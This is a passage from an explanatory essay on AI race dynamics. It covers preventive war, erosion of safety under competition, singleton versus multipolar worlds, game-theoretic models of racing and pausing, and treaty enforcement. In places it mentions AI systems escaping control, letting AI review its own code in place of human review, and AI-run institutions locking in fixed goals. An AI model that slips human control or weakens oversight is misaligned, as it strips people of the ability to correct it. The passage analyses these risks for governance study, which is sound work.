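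*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives further reasons to doubt that AI will lead to preventive war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and an attack might not eliminate the rival's programme. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a visible intelligence explosion might alarm a rival just as much.

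A treaty signed beforehand might not help, because a country with a decisive advantage could break its promises and nobody would be able to punish it, as *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* points out. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) studies how the United States could reassure its rivals. It finds that this is very hard if the rivals are sure the United States will gain such an advantage and abuse it, but easier if they are uncertain. Suppose, in the example, that the rising state's chance of winning will either jump to 100 per cent or stay at 30 per cent. The declining state attacks only if it thinks the jump is more than about 11 per cent likely, so reassurance can prevent a war without removing all doubt.

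The rising state could also give away some of its new strength. Fearon notes that European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make matching gains, which gave the rivals less reason to attack. A leader in AI might likewise share chips or access to its models, though doing so would reduce its lead.

### What competition wears away

Rivalry could also do harm slowly, without a war or any single reckless act. Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) describes a lake with a thousand fish farms. Each would earn $1,000 a month, but each farm's waste costs every farm on the lake $1 a month, so none earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month, and if everyone installs one, each farm earns $700. If one owner then switches his filter off, he earns $999 and the others earn $699. The others have the same reason to switch theirs off, and if they all do, profits return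 to zero.

Alexander thinks that in any intense competition, whoever sacrifices something valuable for an advantage tends to get ahead, the others have to do the same, and in the end nobody is ahead and everyone has lost what they sacrificed. AI developers feel this pressure to sacrifice safety testing, and it also applies to human control. Human code review already slows Anthropic's engineers, so a competitor that let AI review its own code would move faster, at least until something went wrong. An army that waited for a person to approve each shot might lose to one that did not.

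Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the argument to whole societies. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. Rulers who live on oil revenue can often ignore their citizens more easily than rulers who depend on taxes. If AI does most of the work and generates most of the tax revenue, every government might be in the same position as those oil-funded rulers. People would lose their influence without any machine rebellion, through a long series of decisions that each looked sensible, and a country that refused to go along would fall behind.

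Competition does not always have this effect. Rich countries banned child labour and cleaned up their rivers while competing with one another, and customers will pay for products they can trust. Voters could also insist on keeping people in charge, but they would have to do so before they lost their bargaining power. The fish farm example resembles many real problems, including overfishing and pollution, but it is much more speculative to claim that humanity as a whole could lose control in the same way.

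### Peace under one power

A single dominant power could end all of this by decree. It could ban the dangerous weapon, make every fish farm run its filter and take ten extra years to test an AI system, because no rival would be catching up. Bostrom adds that global government could prevent wars between states, reduce military spending and perhaps send more money to the world's poor. He points out that the Cold War rivals could have made themselves much safer and saved trillions of dollars by scrapping most of their nuclear weapons, but decades of negotiation achieved only part of this.

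These benefits depend on who rules. Katzke and Futerman argue that an AI system powerful enough to give a state an advantage over its rivals would give the people who control it the same advantage over their fellow citizens. Past dictators needed soldiers and officials, who could refuse to obey. The Soviet coup of August 1991 collapsed within three days, partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament. AI soldiers and officials might never refuse. A democracy that won the race could therefore lose its freedom to the few people who gave the AI its orders.

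Such a regime might also last much longer than past ones. In *The Totalitarian Threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) argues that the Soviet and Chinese systems softened because new leaders believed in them less than Stalin and Mao had, and because their people could see that other countries were richer and freer. A world government would have no such neighbours. Caplan gave a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and last for a thousand more. He lowered this to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and raised it to 25 per cent if it falls to one. These are guesses, but the 250-fold difference shows how important he thought it was that some countries remain outside the regime's control.

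AI could solve the dictator's problem of finding a loyal successor. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman point out in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that software does not age, and that a change in one copy can be found and repaired by comparing it with many others. An AI system could therefore keep the same goals indefinitely. They conclude that an institution run by such systems could probably pursue a fixed set of aims for millions of years if no outside power was strong enough to stop it. Those aims could be good, such as preventing slavery, but the institution would also preserve its founders' mistakes.

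Someone choosing between rivalry and dominance has to compare a risk that recurs every year with one that may arise only once. If rivalry brings a 0.5 per cent chance of a catastrophic war each year, the chance of at least one in a century is 39 per cent. A 10 per cent chance that a dominant power turns out to be a tyranny would be lower, but tyranny could be the worse outcome, because people might recover from a war but not from a tyranny that had made itself permanent.

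### What an agreement would gain and cost

Rivals who agreed on limits could gain much of the safety that a single ruler would provide without having to trust one, though someone would have to make sacrifices for it. If each could see that the others were not about to leap ahead, none would have reason to attack, and all could keep their safeguards without fear of falling behind.

One drawback of an agreement is that it delays the benefits of AI. Suppose an agreement lowers the risk of human extinction by one percentage point, which would save 80 million expected lives in a population of eight billion. If faster progress in AI would have prevented a million deaths a year, the agreement is worth a delay of up to 80 years on this measure alone. If it would have prevented 30 million a year, about half of all deaths, the limit falls to less than three years. People who agree about the dangers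 of AI may therefore disagree about slowing it down because they expect different benefits from it. Counting future generations strengthens the case for delay if the extra time makes AI safer.

Agreements can also protect whoever is already ahead. A safety rule that costs $50 million a year to follow would take less than 0.1 per cent of Anthropic's revenue but half the revenue of a company that earns $100 million. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need a machine that might help build a virus. A few companies would be easier for the authorities to monitor, but no newcomer could enter their market. Countries that are behind in AI may similarly suspect that a treaty would keep them behind.

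Some technologies would require more intrusive enforcement than others. For weapons that anyone could make at home, Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a collar with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings and alerts human officers to anything suspicious. He estimates that monitoring the whole world would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output. He accepts that despots could use such a system to prevent rebellion, but argues that there may be no time to build one after a danger appears, since a published discovery could become a weapon within days.

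Limits on AI could start much more mildly, with inspectors watching buildings rather than people, because training the most capable models takes huge data centres. But if the computing power needed for a given result keeps falling by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 100,000 chips today will take about 400 in five years. Inspectors would then have to look inside ordinary offices, or the agreement would have to allow models of that strength and control only stronger ones.

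Requiring everyone's consent makes an agreement fragile. Bostrom and colleagues note that the unilateralist's curse also applies when any one actor can block something good. If ten governments each have a 5 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting a good treaty, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one does. Majority rule would solve this, but states would have to let others overrule them on security.

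Some bargains are easier to make early. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) observes that some solutions are available only while nobody knows who will gain power from AGI. Two countries with equal chances of reaching AGI first might both prefer a promise to share the benefits equally over an all-or-nothing gamble. If one country became 90 per cent sure of winning, it would probably ask for much more than half. Even an early agreement would need some way to make the winner keep its promise.

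### The case for a divided world

Defenders of a multipolar world think even a well-meaning central authority would be dangerous, because it would sometimes be wrong and nobody could show it. When the king of Portugal refused to pay for Christopher Columbus's voyage, Columbus went to Spain. In a united Europe, one refusal might have been final. The same freedom also led to Cortés's expedition to Mexico, so people outside Europe suffered greatly from it. Independent countries can try different laws, economies and ways of using AI, and copy whatever works.

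Having several independent states also limits the damage from one government's mistakes. In 1948 the Soviet Union effectively banned genetics and adopted the theories of Trofim Lysenko, whom Stalin backed. Soviet biology lost much of a generation, but scientists elsewhere carried on, and Soviet researchers could learn from them when the ban ended in the 1960s. Under a world government with the same policy, there might have been nobody left to learn from. Bostrom himself warns that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never permit the experiments that would reveal a better one.

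Perhaps most important, people can leave. Nearly three million people moved from East to West Germany between 1949 and 1961, when the East German government built the Berlin Wall to stop them. A government that can lose its workers and scientists has a reason to treat them better. People who stay also benefit, but only while another country will accept those who leave. A singleton could allow its regions to differ, as a federal state does, and let people move between them. But it could also withdraw that permission, and there would be no outside power to object.

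The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein make a similar argument about superintelligent AI systems. If each system has a 10 per cent chance of sharing humanity's values, a world with only one system has a 90 per cent chance of having none that shares them. In a world with many systems, about a tenth would share them, and those might protect people or form alliances that do. The philosophers admit that this fails if the systems fight constant wars, in which humans could die as bystanders. It would also fail if the friendly tenth were too weak to protect people.

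A divided world can also be more dangerous because more powers are able to cause a disaster. If ten powers each have a 10 per cent chance of doing something disastrous, and the chances are independent, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one will. How bad that is depends on whether the disaster spreads. A foolish farm policy mostly hurts the country that adopts it, and that country can copy neighbours that have enough food. An engineered pandemic or an AI system that has escaped control would spread to other countries.

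This suggests dividing power over most things while sharing control of the few technologies that could ruin everyone. Bostrom's argument supports global authority only where failure would devastate civilisation. If a global body inspected data centres and dangerous laboratories but had no say over taxes, speech or migration, countries could still experiment and people could still emigrate. But a body strong enough to overrule a great power on AI might also be strong enough to take over other matters.

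## When does it pay rivals to slow down together?

Rivals do not need a common authority to slow down together if each does better by slowing down whenever the others do. Philosophers, economists and political scientists have built formal models to find out when this is true. The models leave out most of what happens in a real race, so they are more useful for identifying which facts matter than for predicting what rivals will do.

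### Cutting corners to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and some maximum, µ. The team then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first, and its safety level is the chance that the AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't, everyone suffers a disaster.

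A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a working AI, 1 − *e* if another team does, and 0 if there is a disaster. The number *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If two teams have *e* = 1 and µ = 2, and neither knows its own capability or the other's, a team that cuts its safety by one percentage point raises its chance of winning by half a point. But because it would have won half the time anyway, the cut also raises its chance of causing a disaster by half a point. These effects cancel, so neither team gains by cutting safety and both stay fully safe.

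If each team learns its own capability but not the other's, a weak team realises that it can win only by taking risks. In equilibrium, each team sets its safety level at half its capability, so a team at 1.9 is 95 per cent safe and a team at 0.4 is 20 per cent safe. A weak team wins only if the other is weaker still, but this happens often enough to make the overall risk of disaster one in three.

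If both teams know both capabilities, the risk depends on the gap between them. Suppose their capabilities are 1.9 and 1.8, and the leader plans a safety level of 0.5. The follower can win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.4, which gives it nearly a 40 per cent chance of success instead of none. The leader is secure only if it cuts its safety to 0.1, which raises the chance of disaster to 90 per cent. If the follower's capability had been 0.5, the leader could have taken every precaution and still won. Averaged over all possible gaps, the risk is 42 per cent.

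The same formulas give the risk of disaster in other cases.

| Teams | Enmity | µ | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Less enmity makes the race safer, and more teams usually make it more dangerous. The last row is an exception to the idea that knowing about rivals is harmful. When skill matters little and the teams are not bitter enemies, they are safer if each knows every team's position than if each knows only its own.

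### When luck matters

In this model the state with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so a higher score only makes a state more likely to win. How much more likely depends on a number the paper calls decisiveness. A state whose score is 0.2 higher wins 55 per cent of the time if decisiveness is 1, 88 per cent if it is 10, and almost always if it is 50. More decisive races are usually more dangerous because the same cut in safety raises the chance of winning by more.

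When the model includes luck, knowing where rivals stand usually makes the race safer. States compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut safety drastically when they learn they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the second effect outweighs the first only when decisiveness is high. They cite Albert Einstein, who said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

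It is unclear which case AI is closer to. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a technology is a new version of an existing one, and low decisiveness when builders have to search for an approach that works. Larger training runs have improved AI fairly predictably, which suggests that decisiveness is high and that publishing exactly how close the rivals are would be dangerous. But nobody knows whether the same methods will lead to superintelligence.

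Both models are about knowing how strong a rival is. Neither covers information from inspectors about whether a rival is keeping a promise, because each side chooses its safety level once and can't respond to what the other does.

### A prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma?

Katzke and Futerman call the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma because a technology powerful enough to be decisive could also start a war or escape control. They think such a race could avoid a serious risk of war in only three ways. The rival might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no race to win. It might not see how close the project was to succeeding, but the project's data centres, electricity use and supply chains would be hard to hide. Or it might expect to win itself, which would mean a race so close that neither side had time for safety.

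Good security would not solve the problem. It would preserve the lead by stopping spies from stealing the leader's work, but a rival that can't keep up by spying has more reason to attack.

The dangers of racing create a trust dilemma only if they are large enough compared with the prize. Suppose a state values peace at 1, winning and keeping control at *V*, and either defeat or disaster at 0. If racing ends well with probability *q*, a state that races alone has an expected payoff of *q* × *V*. The contest is a trust dilemma if this payoff is less than 1 and a prisoner's dilemma if it is more.

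Katzke and Futerman assume that states mainly want to survive, not to dominate others. In that case *V* is about 1, and any danger at all produces a trust dilemma. But if a government valued victory 1.5 times as much as peace, the danger would have to be more than one in three to produce one. So their conclusion depends on both what states want and how dangerous superintelligence is.

They also argue that verification need not be perfect, because a state that expects large losses from a race will hold back even if it is unsure about its rival. How certain it must be depends on the danger. Suppose *V* = 1 and each side has an even chance of winning if both race.

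| Chance that racing ends in disaster | Confidence in the rival needed for restraint to pay |
|---|---|
| 10% | 82% |
| 25% | 60% |
| 50% | 33% |

A state that puts the danger at 50 per cent can accept weak inspections. A state that puts it at 10 per cent needs good ones, because by holding back it gains little if the rival is honest and loses a 45 per cent chance of winning safely if the rival cheats.

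### When the leader pauses and the laggard races

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, May 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, presents a model that includes both games and allows the rivals to be unequal. Two states each choose between pausing and racing towards artificial superintelligence. Racing adds 0.15 to a state's speed but creates a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if that state wins, whereas a win by a state that pauses is safe. Some of the paper's authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

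The outcome depends on four quantities. The capability gap is how far ahead the leader is, measured on the same scale as the 0.15 gained by racing. The winner's advantage runs from 0, where a safe loss is as good as a safe win, to 1, where the loser gets nothing. The harm from losing control, *C*, is measured relative to the benefit of a safe win, so *C* = 5 means a catastrophe would do five times as much harm as a safe win would do good. The fourth quantity, uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, determines how much luck affects the result.

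Different combinations produce four "worlds". In Preemption, both states race. In Trust, both pausing and both racing are stable, as in a trust dilemma. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races. In Safe Harmony, both pause. With a winner's advantage of 1 and an uncertainty of 0.1, the formulas in the paper give these results:

| Cost of losing control (*C*) | Equal rivals | One rival 0.2 ahead |
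|---|---|---|
| 1 | Preemption | Preemption |
| 2 | Trust | Subversion |
| 5 | Trust | Safe Harmony |
| 10 | Safe Harmony | Safe Harmony |

Subversion, in which the leader pauses while the laggard races, is the most surprising of the four. With *C* = 2 and a lead of 0.2, pausing lowers the leader's chance of winning from 88 per cent to 62 per cent. The leader still pauses because a win is then safer, which raises its average payoff from 0.45 to 0.51. The laggard would have a 12 per cent chance of winning if it paused too, but racing against a paused leader raises that to 38 per cent, so it accepts the risk and races. The chance of catastrophe is about 6 per cent, compared with 15 per cent if both race.

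A lead can therefore either hinder or help restraint. At *C* = 2, equal rivals could both pause if they trusted each other, but a laggard would race however much it trusted the leader. At *C* = 5, equal rivals might still race out of mistrust, but a leader that is 0.2 ahead would pause whatever the laggard did, and the laggard would then pause too.

Hostility between rivals also affects the risk. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, an analysis of similar races, a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Citing an earlier version of that work, Emery-Xu and colleagues report that a wider gap raises the risk when hostility is high and lowers it when hostility is low. The leader might also give the laggard a reason to hold back. *The IAEA Solution* describes a self-enforcing agreement in which the laggard gives up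 one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

Restraint is easier when the winner's advantage is smaller. If that advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, the cost at which equal rivals could both pause drops from 1.6 to 0.8. Doubling the uncertainty has about the same effect, because a state has less reason to take risks to speed up when doing so may not bring victory.

Roussel and colleagues concede that the room for a moratorium looks small today, but they think it is growing because people are taking the danger more seriously. They point to open letters, polls in which most Americans wanted superintelligence delayed until it was safe, and the AI safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023. This is good evidence that concern has spread but weaker evidence about *C*, since a government gives up far less by signing a declaration or funding an institute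 than by leaving a race it thinks it could win.

### Pacing as safety research advances

In the models so far, each side makes one choice. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets rivals watch each other and change speed at any time. Two companies can each develop AI at any speed from 0 to 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed, *g*, less than 1. There is no danger as long as the more advanced company stays at or below the level that safety research has reached. Above that level, a disaster may happen at any moment, and the risk may rise as the gap widens. A disaster ends both companies' profits for good, and this is the only harm the model counts.

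Each unit of a company's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and each unit of its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β. If both race, profits grow at α − β. If both keep pace with safety research, profits grow at only *g*(α − β), but nobody is in danger. Racing therefore brings extra growth of (1 − *g*)(α − β), and pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

effective hazard ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

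The hazard is the rate at which disaster occurs. The effective hazard is the constant rate at which racing would be as valuable as it is under the actual hazard, which may rise over time.

Suppose safety research moves at half the maximum speed, so *g* = 0.5, and α − β is 0.10. The cutoff is then 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05 per unit of time. If the unit is a year, the companies race unless the risk is at least about 5 per cent a year, which compounds to 39 per cent over ten years.

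The second cutoff, (1 − *g*)α, is higher than the first because a leader that slows down alone gives up the full return on its own progress, α, and gets nothing back from its rival, which keeps going. If *g* is 0.5 and α is 0.30, the second cutoff is 0.5 × 0.30, or 0.15.

| Effective hazard per year | Chance of disaster in ten years of racing, if the hazard is constant | What can last |
|---|---|---|
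| Below 0.05 | Below 39% | Racing only |
| 0.05 to 0.15 | 39% to 78% | Racing or pacing |
| Above 0.15 | Above 78% | Pacing, but not racing at all times |

The middle region is a trust dilemma. At a hazard of 0.08, with future profits discounted at 15 per cent a year, pacing is worth ten years of current profits to each company and racing only 7.7. But if one company always races, the other can't remove the danger by slowing down, because the risk depends on whoever is ahead. They can escape this dilemma if each threatens to race forever once the other speeds up. Fudenberg and Koh show that in this region the threat is credible and enough to keep both pacing.

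Faster safety research makes pacing easier, because companies gain less by moving faster than the research does. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the two cutoffs in the example fall from 0.05 and 0.15 to 0.02 and 0.06. Pacing becomes harder when AI is more profitable. If profits responded ten times as strongly to progress, the cutoffs would be ten times higher, and the companies would race unless the chance of disaster in a single year reached about 39 per cent.

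Whether rivals will slow down together also depends on where they start. If one company is ahead, the pacing strategy has it hold back until the other catches up, and then they advance together. A government that sees its lead as protection might not allow this. Even equal rivals will not wait for safety research if AI is already too far ahead of it. In the example with a hazard of 0.08, they would pause for at most about 2.3 years, and they would keep racing if safety research needed longer than that to catch up. Delay can therefore remove the chance to pace, even if nobody's preferences change.

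People who run AI companies presumably care about more than profits, and would lose more than money in a catastrophe. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier if the companies took account of harm to society. The cutoffs are best read as showing only how dangerous AI would have to be before the profit motive alone led companies to restrain themselves.

### Hidden progress and slow news

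Companies can test a new model internally for months before outsiders see it. To study this, Fudenberg and Koh assume that each company's progress becomes visible, profitable and dangerous only after a fixed lag. During the lag, a company that has promised to slow down can race in secret. By the time its rival responds, the company has a lead it can keep.

Below the first cutoff, pacing fails however short the lag, and above the second it can survive however long the lag. Between the two, it survives only if the lag is short enough. With the same numbers as before, the longest lag that allows pacing is about 1 year at a hazard of 0.06 and 3.1 years at 0.08. Both are long compared with the time AI companies usually spend testing a model, but if everything happened ten times faster, the 3.1 years would become less than four months. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing an outside evaluator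 such as METR inside each company could shorten the lag.

Observing a rival more closely does not always help, though. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines companies that cannot restart once they stop. Each company learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay, and suspects that the rival may be a type that never stops.

If both companies are known to be rational, slow news alone is rarely fatal. In one of the paper's examples, a race lasts one unit of time on average before disaster strikes, and endless racing becomes self-enforcing only if news takes more than 15 units to arrive on average. Distrust is a bigger obstacle. Suppose, in the same example, that each company gives the other only an 8 per cent chance of being willing to stop. Three things can happen, depending on how long news takes on average:

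- **More than 2.3 units:** the companies can agree on a date and both stop. Waiting for proof that the other has stopped would be too dangerous.
- **Between 0.6 and 2.3 units:** the agreement collapses, because each company would rather wait for proof. They race until disaster.
- **Less than 0.6 units:** a company can afford to stop first, since a willing rival will soon see it and follow.

Modest improvements in monitoring could therefore make things worse before further improvements made them better. The example is extreme because the companies face near-certain disaster within a few units of time, which is also why so little trust is enough. But real negotiators are also tempted to let the other side go first. That is a reason for both sides to stop on the same day, or in small steps that each can check, instead of asking one to trust the other for years.

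### How far the assumptions hold

Most of these models have two players, each acting as a single decision-maker. Adding developers makes restraint harder, as the five-team case showed, and makes it less likely that all of them will hold back, as with the unilateralist's curse. Agreements among many countries are difficult for the same reasons.

Governments, too, are made up of people with different interests. Roussel and colleagues point out that American politicians have to win elections every few years, and that what helps them win may differ from what is good for the country in the long run. A president might reject a pause whose benefits would come only after the president's term, and companies might lobby against a pause that served the public. But a government could also order all its companies to slow down at once, which would turn a contest among many developers into one between a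 few states.

Another assumption in the models is that a disaster would hit both sides equally. This is plausible for human extinction, but less so for smaller disasters. An AI-assisted cyberattack might cripple a highly computerised economy but do much less damage to a poorer one. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, equal rivals who both put *C* at 2 could agree to pause. If one of them expected to suffer only half as much, its *C* would be 1 and it would race. However, if an accident would mainly hurt the country that caused it, each country would have a reason to be careful even without an agreement.

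Finally, the players in these models know the odds of disaster and agree on them, even if they don't know when it will strike. Real governments don't know the odds or what their rivals think the odds are.

### What if the rivals disagree about the danger?

Disagreement about the risk may matter more than whether the game is a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma, because the risk determines which game each side is playing. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, with equal rivals, a winner's advantage of 1 and an uncertainty of 0.1, pausing alongside a paused rival pays when

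chance of catastrophe × (1 + *C*) ≥ 0.39.

Suppose A and B agree that losing control would be five times as bad as a safe win is good, so that 1 + *C* is 6, and agree on how much speed racing would gain them. But A puts the chance of catastrophe at 15 per cent, and B puts it at 3 per cent. The left side is then 0.9 for A, so A would pause if B did. It is only 0.18 for B, so B races whatever A does. A races too, because it would have to think the danger much greater to pause while B raced.

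A is in a trust dilemma and B is in a prisoner's dilemma, although they face the same technology and value the outcomes the same way. Reassurance from A does not help, because B is not afraid of being cheated. Inspections alone do not help, because B does not want to sign. But if new evidence raised B's estimate from 3 per cent to 6.5 per cent, B would be willing to pause as long as A did, and inspections could then show each side that the other had paused.

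This may be close to the real situation. Roussel and colleagues base their 15 per cent on surveys of AI researchers. In a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the question, put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10 per cent or more, and the rest put it lower. Governments know less about AI than these researchers and have more to gain from believing whatever suits them.

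Disagreement also makes each side's behaviour hard to interpret. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* warns that hedging that seems reasonable to one side can look like aggression to others, and that soldiers, scientists and politicians within one government may interpret the same uncertainty differently. A government that thinks AI is safe will keep building it, but so will one that wants to dominate the world, and a worried rival may be unable to tell which it faces.

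A payment could sometimes persuade a state to pause when evidence can't. In the example, B would pause in return for something worth about 0.17 of a safe win. A could easily afford this, because it would gain about 0.83 from moving from a joint race to a joint pause. But once states are paid for pausing, each has a reason to claim that it isn't worried, and A can't see what B really believes.

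## Why do most international agreements ask so little?

Governments that agree about a danger often sign treaties that require little of them. Countries can refuse to join a treaty and can usually withdraw from one, so a lasting treaty must be self-enforcing, meaning that no party gains by leaving. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) concludes that such treaties can achieve little when many countries share a resource.

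### Why large coalitions fall apart

In the simplest version of Barrett's argument, *N* identical countries share the climate. Each unit of effort by one country brings a benefit of 1 to every country, including the one making the effort. An effort of *q* costs the country making it *q*²/2, so each extra unit costs more than the last. A country acting alone stops at an effort of 1, because further effort would cost it more than it gets back.

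A coalition of *k* countries counts the benefits to all its members, so each member makes an effort of *k*. Countries outside the coalition still make an effort of 1. Total effort is therefore *k*² + *N* − *k*, and each member gets

*k*² + *N* − *k* − *k*²/2.

If one member leaves, the others each reduce their effort to *k* − 1, and the leaver reduces its own to 1. The leaver then gets

(*k* − 1)² + *N* − *k* + 1 − 1/2.

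Staying is at least as good as leaving when

*k*² − 4*k* + 3 ≤ 0.

The left side equals (*k* − 1)(*k* − 3), so the condition fails for any coalition of more than three countries. At most three countries join, no matter how many share the climate.

Suppose there are ten countries and all of them join. Each makes an effort of 10 and gets a net benefit of 50. If one leaves, total effort falls from 100 to 82, so the leaver loses 18 in benefits but saves 49.5 in costs. In a coalition of three, a country that leaves loses 4 in benefits and saves 4 in costs, so it gains nothing by leaving.

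Without a treaty, the ten countries get 95 in total, and with full cooperation they would get 500. A coalition of three raises the total only to 143, about 12 per cent of the possible gain. Each member gets 11.5 and each outsider gets 15.5, so every country would rather stay out and let others join.

| Countries sharing the problem | Largest stable coalition | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
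| 2 | 2 | 100% |
| 3 | 3 | 100% |
| 5 | 3 | 45% |
| 10 | 3 | 12% |
| 20 | 3 | 3% |
| 100 | 3 | 0.1% |

In the first two rows, where only two or three countries matter, the coalition includes all of them and gets the whole gain. Pessimism about climate treaties therefore does not automatically apply to a contest among a few powers. AI might be such a contest if each government can control its own companies.

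But a coalition of three countries is only just stable, because a country that leaves is no worse off. If leaving brought any additional advantage, such as a technology lead over the other two, the coalition would collapse. A coalition of two is slightly more stable. Each country gets 2 by staying and 1.5 by leaving, so the additional advantage would have to exceed 0.5 to make leaving worthwhile. Leaving a climate treaty rarely gives a country the chance to dominate the others, but leaving a treaty on a decisive technology might.

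The limit of three also depends on the assumptions. If costs rise differently with effort, larger coalitions can be stable, though they may still achieve little. Coalitions can be both large and useful when countries differ greatly and those with the most to gain can pay the others to join.

### Repeated play

In Barrett's simplest model, members can respond to a departure only by reducing their own effort a little. Countries that deal with each other year after year can make stronger threats. The political scientist Robert Axelrod built *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) on this idea. He invited experts to submit computer programs to two tournaments, in which the programs played the prisoner's dilemma against one another many times. Tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move, won both. It can never outscore its opponent in a match, but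 it did well overall because it scored highly by cooperating with many programs and the others could not exploit it for long.

With the same prisoner's dilemma payoffs as before (3 for joint restraint, 1 for joint racing and 4 for racing alone), a state that cheats gains 1 in the first round. If its rival then races for ever, the cheater loses 2 in every later round. When each round counts for *δ* times as much as the one before, restraint pays if

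2*δ* ÷ (1 − *δ*) ≥ 1,

which means that *δ* must be at least one third. Most governments look further ahead than that. If the rival needs ten rounds to notice the cheating, however, *δ* must be at least 0.9.

The threat also works only if there are later rounds. Suppose a single round of cheating gives a state a chance *w* of winning for good, after which it gets 4 in every round and nobody can punish it. Restraint is then worthwhile only if *δ*(1 − *w*) is at least one third. With *δ* at 0.9, cheating is better once *w* exceeds 63 per cent. War on the Rocks makes a similar point about AI. Some nuclear agreements rested partly on both sides accepting that they were equally vulnerable, but a race that might end in a lasting monopoly may offer no comparable reason for restraint.

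Agreements among many countries are hard to enforce because punishing a cheater also hurts the countries that impose the punishment. In theory, ten countries could hold a full climate treaty together by threatening to abandon it for ever if anyone cheated. But the nine loyal members would get 41.5 each by carrying on without the cheater, and only 9.5 each by giving up. They would have a strong reason to forgive, and a country that expected forgiveness would not fear the threat. Barrett's second model allows for repeated dealings but counts only threats that the members would not want to renegotiate after a country had cheated. It leads to the same conclusion about large groups.

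### What high compliance shows

Countries mostly obey treaties, even though treaties are hard to enforce. In the early 1990s, the legal scholars Abram and Antonia Chayes and others argued that enforcement hardly matters. They attributed most violations to vague wording, governments that lack the means to comply, or economic and social changes that nobody controls. They recommended clarifying the rules and helping struggling governments comply, because punishment is costly and may set off a cycle of retaliation.

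Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, accept that compliance is high but question the usual explanation for it. They imagine a school board member who has cut her district's music budget. She attends 15 concerts there and 15 in a district that made no cuts, and hears few wrong notes in either. She concludes that the lost rehearsals made no difference, but her district's orchestras may have switched from Mahler to Haydn, who is easier to play. Governments also choose what they attempt, and they seldom spend years negotiating a treaty they expect everyone to break.

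Compliance doesn't measure a treaty's depth, which Downs and colleagues define as how far the treaty requires countries to depart from what they would have done without it. An emissions limit of 100 million tonnes has no depth for a country that was going to emit 98 million, even though the country will comply perfectly.

Treaties that ask for more are harder to keep because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits. In the two-country version of Barrett's example, suppose a treaty requires each country to do *d* more than it would do alone. If both comply, each gains *d* − *d*²/2 a year. A country that cheats gains an additional *d*²/2 until the other responds. When *d* is 0.1, each country gains 0.095 from compliance and could gain only 0.005 more by cheating. When *d* is 1, the most the two countries can usefully do, both figures are 0.5. Raising *d* from 0.1 to 1 therefore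 multiplies the benefit of compliance by about five and the extra gain from cheating by a hundred.

Downs and colleagues find the same pattern in a model of two countries that would each charge tariffs of 100 per cent without a treaty. To support a 5 per cent cut in tariffs, each country must be ready to punish the other for two periods if it cheats. Deeper cuts require longer punishments, and even the threat of permanent punishment can't support a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

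Trade offers the best real-world evidence for this argument. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a country accused of breaking the rules could block a ruling against it, and members authorised retaliation only once. When governments agreed on much deeper cuts to trade barriers in the early 1990s, they also created the World Trade Organization, whose members can retaliate unless everyone objects. Downs and colleagues think countries would not have accepted the deeper cuts without the stronger enforcement.

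Arms control is a harder test for the theory that deep agreements need enforcement. Most of the arms agreements that Downs and colleagues examined demanded little, and one allowed the superpowers' nuclear weapons to increase by 50 to 70 per cent. But Downs and colleagues concede that agreements near the end of the Cold War made large cuts without provisions for punishment. They suggest that these cuts may be less deep than they look, because the Soviet system was changing and the country might have disarmed anyway. That may be right, but nobody can observe what the Soviet Union would have done without the agreements. If every deep treaty without enforcement can be reclassified as shallow in this way, no evidence could count against the theory.

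### Why inspection can be dangerous

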